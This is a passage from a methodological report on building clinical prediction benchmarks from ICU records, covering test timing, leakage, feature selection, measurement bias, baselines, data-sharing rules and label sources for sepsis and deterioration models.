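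Testing a model repeatedly during a stay can show whether it updates its answer when a patient's condition changes. In CodeClinic, some findings, such as sepsis, remain active once they appear, while others, such as ventilation, end when the treatment does, so a model cannot carry every finding forward. However, the 26,000 checkpoints in the released test set come from only 2,000 stays, so they amount to far fewer than 26,000 independent cases.

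In the third design, the builder counts back from the event to set the test time. *A time series driven model for early sepsis prediction* uses the time of diagnosis in eICU as its reference point, with models for windows of 12, 8 and 4 hours. For the invented patient above, whose sepsis began at hour 37, a test six hours before onset would fall at hour 31.

The last option is to test the model when a clinical decision arises, such as at the arrival of a worrying blood result or the start of a vasopressor, because its answer could then change what somebody does. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database*, a review of work on children's intensive care records, suggests that neural networks using raw measurements over time tend to help only when the builder aligns the data to a real decision point, with a clear gap, and when the networks clearly beat simpler models. However,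 decisions arise mostly for patients someone is already worried about, so this design cannot show whether a model would have noticed a patient everybody overlooked.

### Why counting back from the event misleads

At hour 31, staff caring for the invented patient do not know that sepsis will begin in six hours. A hospital cannot run a model "six hours before onset", so a score from that moment describes a situation that staff can never identify in time. Patients who never develop sepsis have no onset, so the builder must invent one for them. If the builder uses the end of the stay, the model has to separate patients about to develop sepsis from patients about to go home, which is much easier than the real task.

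Yuan, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2021) made the general argument in *Temporal bias in case-control design*. Patients who will have an event look like everyone else at first, then increasingly different as it approaches. If a study observes all of them at the same length of time before the event, the model learns only what they look like at that point. A hospital then applies it to patients at every point before an event.

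They demonstrated the problem with childbirth, using 2015 insurance claims for 30,000 women who gave birth between February and December and 30,000 who did not give birth that year, matched by age and postcode area. In one version, the models used a month of records from three months before the birth, or before an assigned date for the other women. In the other, the models used every woman's January records to predict a birth later that year.

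Models trained and tested on the first version scored very well, because all the women who gave birth were about six months pregnant in the records. The same models did far worse when the team tested them on the January records. Women due in October, November or December had only just conceived in January or had not yet conceived, and the models confidently classed them as women who would not give birth. Models trained on January records scored in between, because a January record can reveal little about an autumn birth. A recurrent neural network, the more powerful model, beat logistic regression on the artificial first version but did worse on the realistic January one.

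Pregnancy begins at a definite moment, but sepsis often builds up gradually, so the collapse would not be the same size in intensive care. Earlier researchers had linked heart attacks to a blood protein, lipoprotein(a), after measuring patients only at the time of the attack. In a second experiment, Yuan and colleagues simulated measuring those patients at random earlier moments. The association shrank to between 17% and 64% of its published size if the protein had risen gradually, but barely changed if it had jumped very early and stayed high. Nobody had recorded the protein's earlier course, so the true reduction is unknown.

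They suggest three remedies. The first is to vary the distance from the event at random, provided the windows reach back far enough to cover the whole change. The second is to draw many windows from each patient and weight them by how common they are. The third is to measure time from something identifiable in real time, such as a date or an admission.

Major, Jethani and Aphinyanaphongs (2020), in *Estimating real-world performance of a predictive model*, measured the effect of the choice of test moment. Their models used admissions to a New York hospital to predict whether a patient would die or enter hospice care within a year. Working backwards, they kept each patient's admission nearest to 12 months before death or last contact, which left 23,579 admissions. Working forwards, they followed each admission regardless of how it ended, and kept 92,148.

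The two models scored about equally well on test sets drawn at random from each cohort. The team then ran both on admissions from 2017, which they had held out and not filtered in either way. The forward model had an AUROC of 0.883 and the backward model 0.832. Part of this difference may come from the forward model's much larger training set, but results on the backward test set had not shown that the backward model would do worse.

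### One model tested in three ways

The clearest evidence on intensive care comes from *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026), which kept the model and patients the same and varied only the method of testing. The researchers trained a neural network on MIMIC-IV to estimate, every hour, the chance that sepsis would begin within six hours. They ran it without retraining on BerlinICU, a set of 40,132 stays in eight units at the Charité hospital in Berlin from 2012 to 2021. Sepsis occurred in 4,134 stays (10.3%).

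The team compared three strategies:

- Continuous evaluation counts the prediction at every hour before onset. For the invented patient, the estimates at hours 31 to 36 should be high and the earlier ones low. Every hour counts as negative for a patient without sepsis, and weights stop long stays from dominating the score.
- Fixed-horizon evaluation takes one prediction per patient, a set number of hours before onset. With six hours, this is hour 31 for the invented patient.
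- Peak-score evaluation takes each patient's highest estimate before onset. It imitates an alarm that sounds the first time the estimate crosses a threshold.

All three need an end point for the controls, the patients without sepsis. One choice is the last available record, at discharge or after seven days. The alternative is onset matching, which pairs each control at random with a septic patient whose sepsis began no later in the stay than the control's last record, and gives the control that patient's onset time as a pretend onset. A control who stayed 60 hours could be paired with the invented patient and receive a pretend onset at hour 37, but one who stayed 30 hours could not. Onset matching therefore tests the model at similar hours after admission in both groups.

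| Strategy | AUROC on BerlinICU, unmatched | Effect of matching on BerlinICU | Effect of matching on MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous, 6 hours | 0.67 | little change | −0.06 |
| Fixed horizon, 6 hours | 0.61 | little change | −0.14 |
| Peak score | about the same as continuous | +0.08 | +0.04 |

The model had scored 0.84 on its home test set from MIMIC-IV under unmatched continuous evaluation. Some of the drop to 0.67 reflects the move to another country's patients and records. With onset matching on both test sets, the drop was 0.11 instead of 0.17, so the easy controls in the unmatched MIMIC-IV evaluation had made it look larger.

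The fixed-horizon score on MIMIC-IV dropped by 0.14 with matching because, without it, the model was tested on each control six hours before the end of the record, when most were stable and close to discharge. When the team plotted predicted risk over time, it fell markedly for unmatched controls as discharge approached but stayed closer to the septic patients' level for matched controls. On BerlinICU, the unmatched fixed-horizon score was higher than the matched score at most other horizons, but not at six hours.

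Peak scores depend on the length of the stay because the highest of many numbers tends to be higher than the highest of a few. If a healthy patient's hourly estimate has a 2% chance of crossing the alarm threshold, independently each hour, the chance of at least one false alarm is 38% over one day (1 − 0.98²⁴) and 77% over three days (1 − 0.98⁷²). Real estimates change slowly from hour to hour, which weakens the effect but doesn't reverse it. Controls monitored for longer than the septic patients have more chances to reach a high peak, which makes the model look worse. This is why matching raised the peak-score AUROC in both hospitals. When controls leave early, the same effect makes the model look better.

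The team also tested horizons of up to 100 hours, since a real sepsis signal should fade that far ahead. The AUROC fell towards chance on BerlinICU but stayed elevated on MIMIC-IV, which suggests that the model had partly learned to recognise generally sick patients or the practices of the Boston hospital.

*The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* recommends continuous evaluation without matching, because a real monitoring system also watches patients who are about to go home. This is a good argument for estimating performance on a ward. Matching is better for a controlled benchmark, which is meant to test whether the model detects illness, because including the easy hours before discharge makes that harder to determine. But matching only equalizes time since admission. Under a fixed horizon, every septic patient is still tested exactly six hours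 before onset, so Yuan and colleagues' objection still applies.

### Testing before clinicians have acted

A prediction made before the official onset of sepsis can still be useless. The invented patient met the criteria at hour 37, but a doctor had ordered cultures and antibiotics at hour 35. An alert at hour 36 would count as an early warning in most studies but would give the doctor no new information. Researchers therefore count only the predictions made before a recognition proxy, a recorded act that they take as the first sign that clinicians suspected the condition.

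Kamran and colleagues did this for the sepsis model from Epic, which sells electronic record systems to hospitals. The model, a regression, produced a new score every 20 minutes. The team examined 77,582 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan between 2018 and 2020, of which 3,766 (4.9%) involved sepsis. Their proxies were orders for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a lactate test or a blood culture. In 84.8% of the septic hospitalisations, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the sepsis criteria. The team took each patient's highest score up to one of three cut-offs.

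| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the sepsis criteria were met | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUROC of 0.47 is no better than guessing. A good part of the drop probably came from having to predict earlier with less information, though Epic's model may also have relied on doctors' suspicions, which show in the orders it used as inputs. To test whether that reliance explained the drop, the team built a second model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without orders. Its AUROC also fell, from 0.60 before the criteria to 0.51 before treatment, a loss of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for Epic's model.

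Length of stay may also have contributed. Patients without sepsis stayed a median of 86 hours, while septic patients met the criteria a median of 5 hours after admission. Scoring a patient over 86 hours gives far more chances for a high maximum, which could push an AUROC slightly below 0.5.

The result also depends on the proxy. When the team cut off predictions at the blood culture order alone, the AUROC was 0.53, and at the fluid order alone it was 0.61. No order perfectly records what a doctor was thinking. Among septic patients who received antibiotics, the order came a median of 55 minutes before they met the sepsis criteria, but for a quarter of them it came more than 11 hours before. Some of those orders may have been for another infection or as a precaution before surgery. A proxy that comes too early excludes useful predictions, while one that comes too late includes predictions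 that clinicians no longer needed. *Machine Learning on the Pediatric Intensive Care (PIC) Database* recommends that researchers publish the code for such definitions and repeat the analysis with others, such as one without antibiotics.

Epic's updated sepsis model did much better. Wong, Currey and colleagues (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems, each of which had tuned the new version on its own past patients. The team set the cut-off at the earliest order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

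| Health system | AUROC before the sepsis criteria | AUROC before clinicians' first order | Septic encounters excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 15.4% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 0.89 | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 0.90 | 20.0% |

The old model scored the same encounters in the background. It did worse than the updated model at every site, and its performance dropped when the team moved the cut-off to the clinicians' first order. This comparison on the same patients is good evidence that the update itself improved the predictions. However, the two studies defined sepsis differently, so the difference between Michigan's 0.47 and 0.80 does not measure the improvement.

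The newer study's figures look better than a clinician might expect, partly because Wong and colleagues left out the septic patients who met the criteria within an hour, before a blood count was available (last column of the table). They did so because Epic advises against relying on scores that early, but a hospital cannot leave out these patients, who made up almost a third of the septic encounters at Michigan.

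The alerts were also live, so a doctor could have ordered antibiotics in response to one. That order would then have served as the proxy for when the doctor recognized sepsis, and the model would have received credit for being ahead of the doctor. The team acknowledged that alerts may have changed when clinicians ordered treatment. They found that the rate of sepsis did not change after the switch, which suggests that the alerts did not affect the number of cases but does not show whether they affected the timing of orders.

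The third feature is the peak score. Most encounters without sepsis were short, with a median of 0.2 days at Emory and MetroHealth, the two sites with the highest AUROCs. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested how much using the peak score matters, on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals around Boston where the updated model ran silently. Using each patient's highest score, they obtained an AUROC of 0.86. For each hour of the stay, they then took each patient's highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The average AUROC was 0.62, and false alerts rose from about 6 to 24 for every correct one.

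They blame what they call outcome-dependent prediction selection, in which a patient's outcome determines which predictions count. For septic patients, the analysis took the peak only from the eight hours before onset and discarded any earlier false alarms. For the rest, it took the peak from the whole stay, which was typically under five hours.

The 0.62 may understate the model's general performance. Tuttle and colleagues used Epic's generic version without local tuning and averaged scores calculated separately for each hour. Such an average doesn't measure whether a model predicts higher risk in the first hours, when risk is highest. When Wong's team scored individual predictions with a 12-hour horizon, they found AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.85. Both sets of figures are lower than the peak scores from the same hospitals.

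### Hidden uses of the future

Leakage is information in a test case that would not have been available at the evaluation time. It comes more often from the rules that select patients and assemble the data than from the direct inclusion of later measurements, which most builders know to exclude.

A minimum stay is the most common example. Ossowski and colleagues kept only stays of at least 48 hours, so that every patient had all 13 checkpoints. At the hour-4 checkpoint, the builder therefore knows that the patient will be alive and in the unit 44 hours later. In the MIMIC-IV data used for the sepsis model above, the median stay was 1.7 days, so this rule would remove more than half of the stays, including those of the patients who died or recovered fastest. A safer rule is to require only that the patient is in the unit at the checkpoint being tested, and to accept that later checkpoints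 have fewer patients.

For outcomes based on blood results and vital signs, Lee and colleagues included only patients with a measurement between hours 24 and 48. This rule is hard to avoid, because without a measurement nobody can tell whether, for example, a patient's potassium became dangerously high. But like requiring a lactate result, it probably leaves a group that is sicker on average than all the patients present at hour 24.

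Selecting controls can also introduce information from the future. Suppose a benchmark tests patients at hour 24 with a 24-hour horizon, and one of them develops sepsis on day nine. This patient is a negative case at hour 24. If the benchmark accepts only patients who never develop sepsis as controls, it excludes this patient, and its controls are healthier than the patients without sepsis on a real ward at that hour. Defining a negative case only by what happens within the horizon avoids this.

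Laboratory results are easy to misplace in time because MIMIC-IV stores two times for most of them, one close to when staff took the sample and a later one for when the result became available. Filtering by the earlier time gives the model results that nobody had seen yet. The gap between the two times may be minutes for lactate, as in the invented patient's case, but it can be days for a blood culture because the laboratory must wait for bacteria to grow.

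Diagnosis codes are worse, since billing staff assign them after discharge. They can enter a benchmark indirectly through a severity score. SAPS II, one of the scores in CriticalWindow-24, adds points for metastatic cancer. A builder who looks up the cancer in the discharge codes may be using a diagnosis that doctors made on the last day of the stay.

Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Retrospective Sepsis Classification Based on Elixhauser Comorbidity Groups*, describe how several of these problems can occur together. They compared eight types of model on MIMIC-IV patients in 27 groups defined by chronic disease, and the best types reached AUROCs above 0.80 in many groups. They then audited their surviving code, which selected patients for one group and trained three types of model. The code identified sepsis by diagnosis codes and used the admission time as the time of sepsis.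 Controls were patients with no sepsis code anywhere in their records. The code took measurements from the first admission for the chronic disease onwards, with no verified cut-off before the admission for sepsis.

The data may therefore include measurements from after the onset of sepsis, and the team could not check the other groups because the scripts no longer existed. Wu and colleagues call their task the classification of past records and state that leakage cannot be excluded. An AUROC of 0.80 in such a study indicates that the records of septic patients differ from other records, but it is not evidence that a model could warn of sepsis in advance. Benchmark builders can avoid this problem by storing the evaluation time for every case and the time each value became available, so that a short program can confirm that no value became available after the evaluation time.

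### The lactate example at hour 24

In the invented lactate example, the builder sets the evaluation time at hour 24 after admission to intensive care. The look-back window covers the stay up to that point, and the prediction horizon follows without a gap, from hour 24 to hour 48. A "recent" lactate is one the laboratory released between hours 18 and 24, and the blood pressure is the last one charted by hour 24. Patients must still be in the unit at hour 24 but need not stay until hour 48, so a patient who dies at hour 30 remains in the benchmark.

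These settings exclude everyone who died or left the unit during the first day, and patients with no lactate result in the six hours before hour 24. They also exclude patients already on a vasopressor at hour 24, including many whose doctors recognised the danger early. A patient who arrived with a lactate of 6 mmol/L that fell to 2 by the next morning counts as low-lactate. The high-lactate strata therefore contain people whose lactate stayed high or rose late, and a model's score on them is weak evidence of how it performs in the first hours of illness. Those hours matter because 72% of sepsis in the Boston-area hospitals that Tuttle and colleagues studied began within 12 hours of arrival. To cover them, the builder would need a second set of cases with a much earlier evaluation time.

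## Choosing the few facts the model sees

By the evaluation time, a patient's record may hold thousands of entries, and the feature set is the small part that the model receives. Broad suites tend to supply as much as they can, but a controlled benchmark benefits from a short list. Every model then works from the same evidence, so a difference in score has to come from the models. Errors are also easier to trace, because if a case contains eight facts and a model gives a low risk to a patient whose lactate is 5 mmol/L, the builder has only seven other facts to check for what outweighed it.

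A short list also makes it easier to alter one fact without contradicting the rest of the case. Wang and colleagues gave their models composite severity scores, including SAPS II and SOFA, both of which use blood pressure. Anyone who changed the blood pressure in such a case would have to recalculate the scores too.

A model given only a few facts may fail because it lacks something that anyone at the bedside would know. The Glasgow Coma Scale, for example, rates consciousness from 3 (none) to 15 (normal). A score of 6 is alarming, but it means much less if staff have sedated the patient for ventilation. A model given the score but no record of sedation cannot tell whether the drugs explain it, and its mistakes would reflect the choice of features.

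To check the choice of facts, researchers can ask clinicians to answer the same cases from the same facts. *EarlyDx* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did this with a benchmark of 154,834 emergency visits from MIMIC-IV, in which models read the record as it stood at admission and list the patient's diagnoses. A clinician did the same for 1,000 random visits and found 68% of the diagnoses that the record supported, but only 20% of the clinician's suggestions were among those diagnoses. GPT-5.5 found 77%, and 27% of its suggestions were among them. Long lists of wrong suggestions are therefore not unique to models. The record omits how the patient looked, and the answer key omits conditions that doctors considered and ruled out.

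In the same check, the clinician found 78% of cases of six dangerous conditions, such as heart attack and sepsis, and 44% of the clinician's warnings were correct. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 found 75% and 85% of cases, but only 25% to 28% of their warnings were correct. The facts therefore allowed a better balance between finding cases and avoiding false warnings than the models achieved, although this comparison rests on one clinician and the groups of cases were not identical. A builder could strengthen the check by having clinicians answer first from the short list and then from the full record. A large improvement with the full record would mean that the list is too short.

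### Turning a record into a case

The builder starts with the variables in the hypotheses, here lactate and blood pressure, and adds what a clinician would want to know before judging how ill the patient is. The choice also depends on how many visits have each fact available at the evaluation time. In *EarlyDx*, only 16% of the visits had current laboratory results in the input, because most results for admitted patients are timestamped at or after admission. A benchmark about blood tests would need a later evaluation time.

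Each variable then needs its own look-back window, because a heart rate from ten hours ago is out of date, while a creatinine from ten hours ago is usually still informative. Li and colleagues tested the effect of counting results only from the time when staff could read them, instead of from the time of the test. This changed the input for 25.9% of visits and lowered their best model's F1 score from 0.546 to 0.512. The F1 score combines sensitivity and positive predictive value on a scale from 0 to 1.

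The next choice is between the last value and a summary of several. The last value is easy to alter, but a single reading may be a fluke. One of the conditions for anticipating a vasopressor in *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (2026) is that the two most recent mean arterial pressures are both below 65 mmHg. Summaries have a subtler problem because they can depend on how often staff take readings. Suppose two patients have the same fluctuating blood pressure, and staff measure one every hour and the other every 15 minutes. Over six hours, the lowest of 24 readings will tend to be lower than the lowest of six, so the second patient can look sicker only because staff measured more often.

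Databases such as MIMIC-IV contain impossible values, so the builder needs to filter out readings that fall outside a plausible range for each variable. A mean arterial pressure of 290 mmHg is almost certainly an error. But too narrow a range would delete real readings from dying patients, who have the most extreme values. The builder also needs to filter before sorting patients into strata. Otherwise a false reading of 4 mmHg could put a patient in a low-pressure stratum while the case shows a pressure of 80.

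No way of handling missing values is neutral. Dropping incomplete cases changes the population, and filling the gap with a normal value implies that the patient is healthy in that respect. Filling it with an estimate from similar patients can also bias the result, as the lactate data below show. Writing "not measured" is accurate, but it reveals to the model that nobody ordered the test.

Finally, the builder writes out each case, as a row of numbers for a regression or as a table or sentences for a language model. Either way, every case should have the same order, with units, the age of each measurement and an explicit mark for missing values. Li and colleagues wrote absent fields as "None". A clinician reviewed a model's explanations for 1,000 of their cases and found that old chronic conditions sometimes displaced the acute problem, such as cirrhosis in place of the confusion it had caused.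 The team therefore recommended a separate, labelled field for past history.

The invented lactate example uses eight features. The last column describes one invented patient from the stratum with high lactate and normal blood pressure.

| Feature | Value shown at hour 24 | Plausible range | Invented patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | at admission | 18 or over | 67 years |
| Mean arterial pressure | last charted | 10–200 mmHg | 72 |
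| Heart rate | last charted | 10–300 per minute | 104 |
| Breathing rate | last charted | 2–80 per minute | 22 |
| Temperature | last charted | 25–43 °C | 37.9 |
| Glasgow Coma Scale | last charted | 3–15 | 14 |
| Lactate | last released, hours 18 to 24 | 0.1–35 mmol/L | 4.6 |
| Creatinine | last released | 0.1–30 mg/dL | 1.3 |

The list omits drugs, orders and the number of measurements staff took. It also omits sedation, so the builder should report patients on ventilators separately.

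### Why the presence of a measurement is evidence

Doctors order a lactate test mostly when something worries them, so the presence of a lactate result in a record reflects some of the doctor's judgement, whatever the result. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) separates a clinician's decision to order a test from the result, which comes from the patient's body. It cites earlier work in which patients with a normal white blood cell count taken at an unusual hour were less likely to survive three years than patients with an abnormal count.

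Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut*, give a formula for how much an order can reveal. Let b₁ be the share of patients who will deteriorate about whom doctors are already worried, and b₀ the same share among the other patients. Let q₁ be the share of worrying patients who get the test, and q₀ the share of the rest who get it. If the order depends on the outcome only through the doctors' worry, then

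share tested among those who deteriorate − share tested among the others = (q₁ − q₀)(b₁ − b₀).

Suppose that doctors worry about 70% of the patients who will deteriorate and 20% of the others, and that they test 90% of the patients who worry them and 30% of the rest. Then 72% of the patients who will deteriorate have a result, compared with 42% of the others. This difference of 0.30 is the difference in testing rates (0.6) times the difference in how often doctors worry (0.5). It is zero if a protocol requires the test for everyone or if the doctors' worry is no better than chance, and then the presence of a result doesn't help predict who will deteriorate.

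Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues tested how well models perform using such traces. They used billing data from 42,896,026 hospitalisations at 973 US hospitals, including each patient's demographics, admission details and first-day charges. The charges show which tests staff performed and which drugs they gave, but not the test results. They compared their neural networks with published models that used full records, including notes, vital signs and laboratory results.

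| Outcome | AUROC, billing data | AUROC, full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of seven days or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The two sets of models came from different patients, so the gaps are only approximate. The billing models also had less data, since a patient who arrived at 11:30 p.m. had only half an hour of charges on the first day. Many charges are routine, and the data do not show which ones came from a doctor's suspicion. The results are still a useful baseline, because a model that scores 0.89 for predicting death in hospital may have learned little beyond what the staff's actions already imply.

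The best direct evidence on lactate is from Delord (2026), *Non-Invariance in Nested Prediction Models under Selective Predictor Availability*. Delord took 12,000 public records of intensive care stays of at least 48 hours, from a predecessor of MIMIC-IV, and analysed the 11,362 with complete basic data. Staff measured lactate within the first 24 hours in 50.6% of these stays.

| | Lactate measured | Not measured |
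|---|---|---|
| Stays | 5,752 | 5,610 |
| On mechanical ventilation | 78.1% | 44.1% |
| Lowest coma score, median | 6 | 13 |
| Died in hospital | 18.4% | 10.3% |

Delord then trained a regression on the patients who had a lactate result, leaving lactate out, and applied it to those without one. It used age, sex, type of unit, heart rate, coma score and four blood tests. It predicted that 12.3% of the unmeasured patients would die, and 10.3% did. These recorded facts explained about six of the eight percentage points between the two groups' death rates. The other two points reflect something doctors saw that was not among the model's inputs.

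Estimating the missing lactates did not remove the error. Delord filled each gap with values typical of measured patients with similar features, but the model with lactate still overestimated the risk by 2.0 points, almost the same as before. This method gives unmeasured patients the lactates of patients whose doctors were worried enough to test. In Delord's simulations, the error disappeared when the decision to test depended only on facts the model had. A builder can look for the problem by checking whether facts outside the feature set, such as ventilation, help predict who gets the test.

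Every patient in the invented lactate example has a recent lactate, so a model cannot use the presence of a result as a shortcut to tell them apart. For the same reason, the benchmark cannot show how a model handles the half or so of patients who had no lactate test.

Habits of measurement differ between hospitals, so a model that relies on them may not transfer. Among intensive care patients who did not go on to receive a vasopressor, 63% at the MIMIC hospital in Boston had a lactate result in the first day, compared with about 10% at a hospital system in Memphis. Logistic regressions trained separately on records from each site predicted the start of a vasopressor from vital signs and blood results, from indicators of whether staff had measured each one recently, or from both. Models with both kinds of input did best at the hospital that supplied their training data. But in Memphis, adding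 the indicators to the Boston model improved it in only two of 24 comparisons, and the Boston model that used indicators alone was often no better than chance.

The indicators were still useful during training. Without them, the Boston regression had learned an odd relationship between blood pressure and risk, and including them corrected it. The Boston models that transferred best were trained on both kinds of input but made predictions without the indicators. This suggests that a benchmark builder should keep measurement habits out of the test cases but can accept models that were trained on them.

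### Four problems, and what a leakage check finds

Yang and colleagues list four problems in predicting from clinical records and argue that leakage checks find only the first. Their paper is a viewpoint with formal proofs and no new patient data, but the claim can be tested on invented cases. The short program in the previous section checks that no input became available after the evaluation time. The table shows that program applied to a test at hour 24.

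| Problem | Invented case | Does the program catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Later information enters the inputs | A discharge code for sepsis | Yes |
| Clinicians' judgement enters the inputs | A lactate test that a worried doctor ordered at hour 22, with the result out at hour 23 | No, because the result was available |
| Clinicians' judgement shapes the outcome | "Received a vasopressor by hour 48" counts as deterioration | No, because the program checks only inputs |
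| Treatment changes the outcome | Antibiotics at hour 26 save a patient whom the model rated as high risk | No, because every input was in time |

The claim holds in these cases, partly because Yang and colleagues define leakage by time. Some researchers use the word more broadly, for any input that would not exist in the situation where a hospital wants the model's help. A reviewer who uses that definition would object to the worried doctor's test, but would have to know why the doctor ordered it, and the reason is seldom recorded. Yang and colleagues also argue that testing a model at another hospital does not settle the matter. That seems too strong a claim about the inputs, since the move from Boston to Memphis did expose the models' dependence on measurement habits, though it would not expose a habit that both hospitals share.

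A model's inputs can reveal that staff already suspect an illness. One remedy is to trace where each input came from and to score only the predictions made before an event that roughly marks when staff recognized the illness, then repeat the test with other such events. The old Epic sepsis model's AUROC fell to 0.47 in a test of this kind. Removing orders from the inputs is not enough, because worried staff also take vital signs more often.

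One of their proofs describes a model with an AUROC of 1 and no value as an early warning. At hour 1, a doctor becomes worried about exactly those patients who will later have a complication, and orders a test for each. At hour 2, the model reads the orders and raises alerts for the same patients. The alerts come well before the recorded complications, but an hour after the doctor became worried.

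The builder can address the third and fourth problems mainly by stating precisely what the outcome means. A high risk estimate may have been correct even if the patient then survived with treatment, so such predictions concern outcomes under the care the hospital actually gave.

### Testing for a trivial solution

A benchmark has a trivial solution if one variable or a one-line rule scores as well as the models. It then tests little more than whether a model can read that variable or apply that rule. Checking single variables is easy because AUROC depends only on how patients are ranked, so each variable's values can serve directly as risk scores. If a neural network scored 0.78 on the invented lactate example and lactate alone scored 0.77, the network would have shown no skill beyond reading lactate, though it might have some that this benchmark could not measure.

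The builder should add two baselines: a program that gives every patient the same answer, and a rule such as "alert if lactate is at least 4 or mean arterial pressure is below 65". Comparing the model with them within each stratum is also useful. In the stratum with high lactate and normal pressure, the rule flags every patient, so only a model that uses the remaining differences between patients can separate those who deteriorate from those who don't.

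*When Copying Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tested models that forecast the next entries on a recurring clinical assessment form. A rule that copied the previous entries was right 96.19% of the time, and no model consistently beat it. This figure depends on how the benchmark builder treats blanks. On this form, a single answer of "no organ dysfunction" fills many other fields with zeros, and without these automatic zeros the rule's accuracy is 94.04%.

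The comparison is fair only if the rule is sensible, because a system that looks impressive beside a poor rule might look ordinary beside a better one. *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* used a threshold rule as a baseline on 100 stays from three databases, with 206 events in which a single measurement deteriorated. The rule caught 148 of the events but raised 2,707 alerts, of which 5.5% were correct. With a 12-hour pause after each alert, it caught 146 events and raised 409 alerts, of which 35.7% were correct.

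Li and colleagues ran several such baselines on *EarlyDx*. Always guessing the three most common diagnoses gave an F1 score of 0.05, and copying the diagnoses of the most similar past patient gave 0.13. Their best model, a small language model trained on the task, scored 0.51. It still scored 0.34 when given only the patient's demographics and main complaint, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.28 with the whole record. In addition, 43% of the supported diagnoses appeared word for word in the input. Language models without special training did much better on these than on the rest, while the clinician did about equally well on both. A builder who wants to test inference should therefore search the inputs for the answers and score the diagnoses that appear there separately from those that don't.

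### A language model and a trained model on the same 18 facts

*Prompt-Sensitive Decision Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) compares two models on the same inputs. The patients were adults in intensive care at three hospitals with bleeding in the brain not caused by injury. Each record had 18 facts from admission, such as pupil size, coma scores and vasopressor use. One model was a set of boosted decision trees trained on 1,016 of the patients. The other was GPT-5.3 Instant, used through the ChatGPT website in March 2026 with four versions of the instructions. Both estimated the risk of death for another 435 patients, of whom 86 (19.8%) died.

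| Model | AUROC | Sensitivity at 0.5 | Specificity at 0.5 | Best-balanced threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained decision trees | 0.913 | 58.1% | 95.1% | 0.16 |
| GPT, instructions only | 0.874 | 96.5% | 56.0% | 0.86 |
| GPT, with examples | 0.861 | 98.8% | 38.0% | 0.86 |
| GPT, with step-by-step reasoning | 0.868 | 89.5% | 64.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT, with both | 0.864 | 89.5% | 67.1% | 0.74 |

The trees and the language model received identical inputs, so the trees' higher AUROC cannot come from extra evidence about the patients. It may well come from training on patients from the same three hospitals, which the language model lacked. The wording of the instructions hardly changed how well GPT ranked the patients, but it greatly changed the size of GPT's risk estimates. When the prompt included examples, GPT gave about 69% of patients a risk of death of 50% or more. Its average estimate must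 therefore have been at least about 35%, far above the 20% of patients who died. A benchmark that counts alerts at a fixed threshold would mostly measure this difference in the size of the estimates.

The comparison has weaknesses that a builder can avoid. All the examples were patients who died, which may explain why the version that included them raised the most alarms. The team submitted all 435 patients in a single batch, so one patient's estimate could have depended on the others. They also ran each version only once, and GPT-5.3 Instant is no longer among the strongest models. The trees relied most on vasopressor use, which reflects a doctor's decision as well as the patient's illness, so some of their advantage may come from doctors' judgement.

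### Sending cases to outside models

The PhysioNet agreement still bans sharing data, but the guidance on how the ban applies to language models has changed. PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) ruled out ChatGPT and OpenAI's own API, but suggested Microsoft's Azure OpenAI if researchers opted out of human review. The 2025 notice no longer recommends any service. It warns that even a promise of "zero data retention" may not be enough, because a provider may still log or cache the data. PhysioNet's *Latest News* (2026) listed no newer rule on language models in late November 2026.

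Li and colleagues worked within these terms by running most models on their own machines, including those that processed the full set of records. They sent only the 6,975 test cases to outside companies, using Azure for GPT-5.5 with human review switched off and Anthropic's service for Claude Opus 4.8 under a zero-retention agreement. Access limits make a benchmark harder for outsiders to rerun. The team's code is public, but other researchers need MIMIC credentials to obtain the cases. Since July 2025, PhysioNet has also blocked users in or affiliated with certain countries, including China and Russia, from some of its restricted datasets to comply with US law.

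Models may also have been trained on public records, so a good score could reflect memory. Li and colleagues gave models the first half of 200 radiology reports and asked them to continue each one. They compared each continuation with the real second half and, to allow for stock phrases, with a random report. The rate of exact ten-token matches (tokens are words or parts of words) was 6.3% for GPT-5.5 and 3.2% for Claude Opus 4.8, and there were none with the random reports. Nemotron, an open-weight model, had no exact matches. The longest match was twelve tokens, which could still be standard wording, so the test neither proves nor rules out memorisation.

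Developers sometimes deliberately train medical models on patient records. Nemecek and Yun (2025), in *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models*, tested whether an outsider could tell which records one such model was trained on, and found a limited but measurable signal. Eight rounded numbers are probably harder for a model to recognise than a full radiology report, but a builder who wants firmer evidence could run the same benchmark on records from a hospital that has never released any.

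## Deciding which answer counts as correct

The reference label, the answer that counts as correct, can come from five main sources, and a high score means something different with each.

| Source of the label | What a high score means | How the label can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| What the clinicians did | The model acts as this hospital's staff did | Staff made a mistake, or aimed for comfort instead of recovery |
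| What later happened to the patient | The model anticipates events under the care the hospital gave | Treatment prevented the event, or nobody recorded it |
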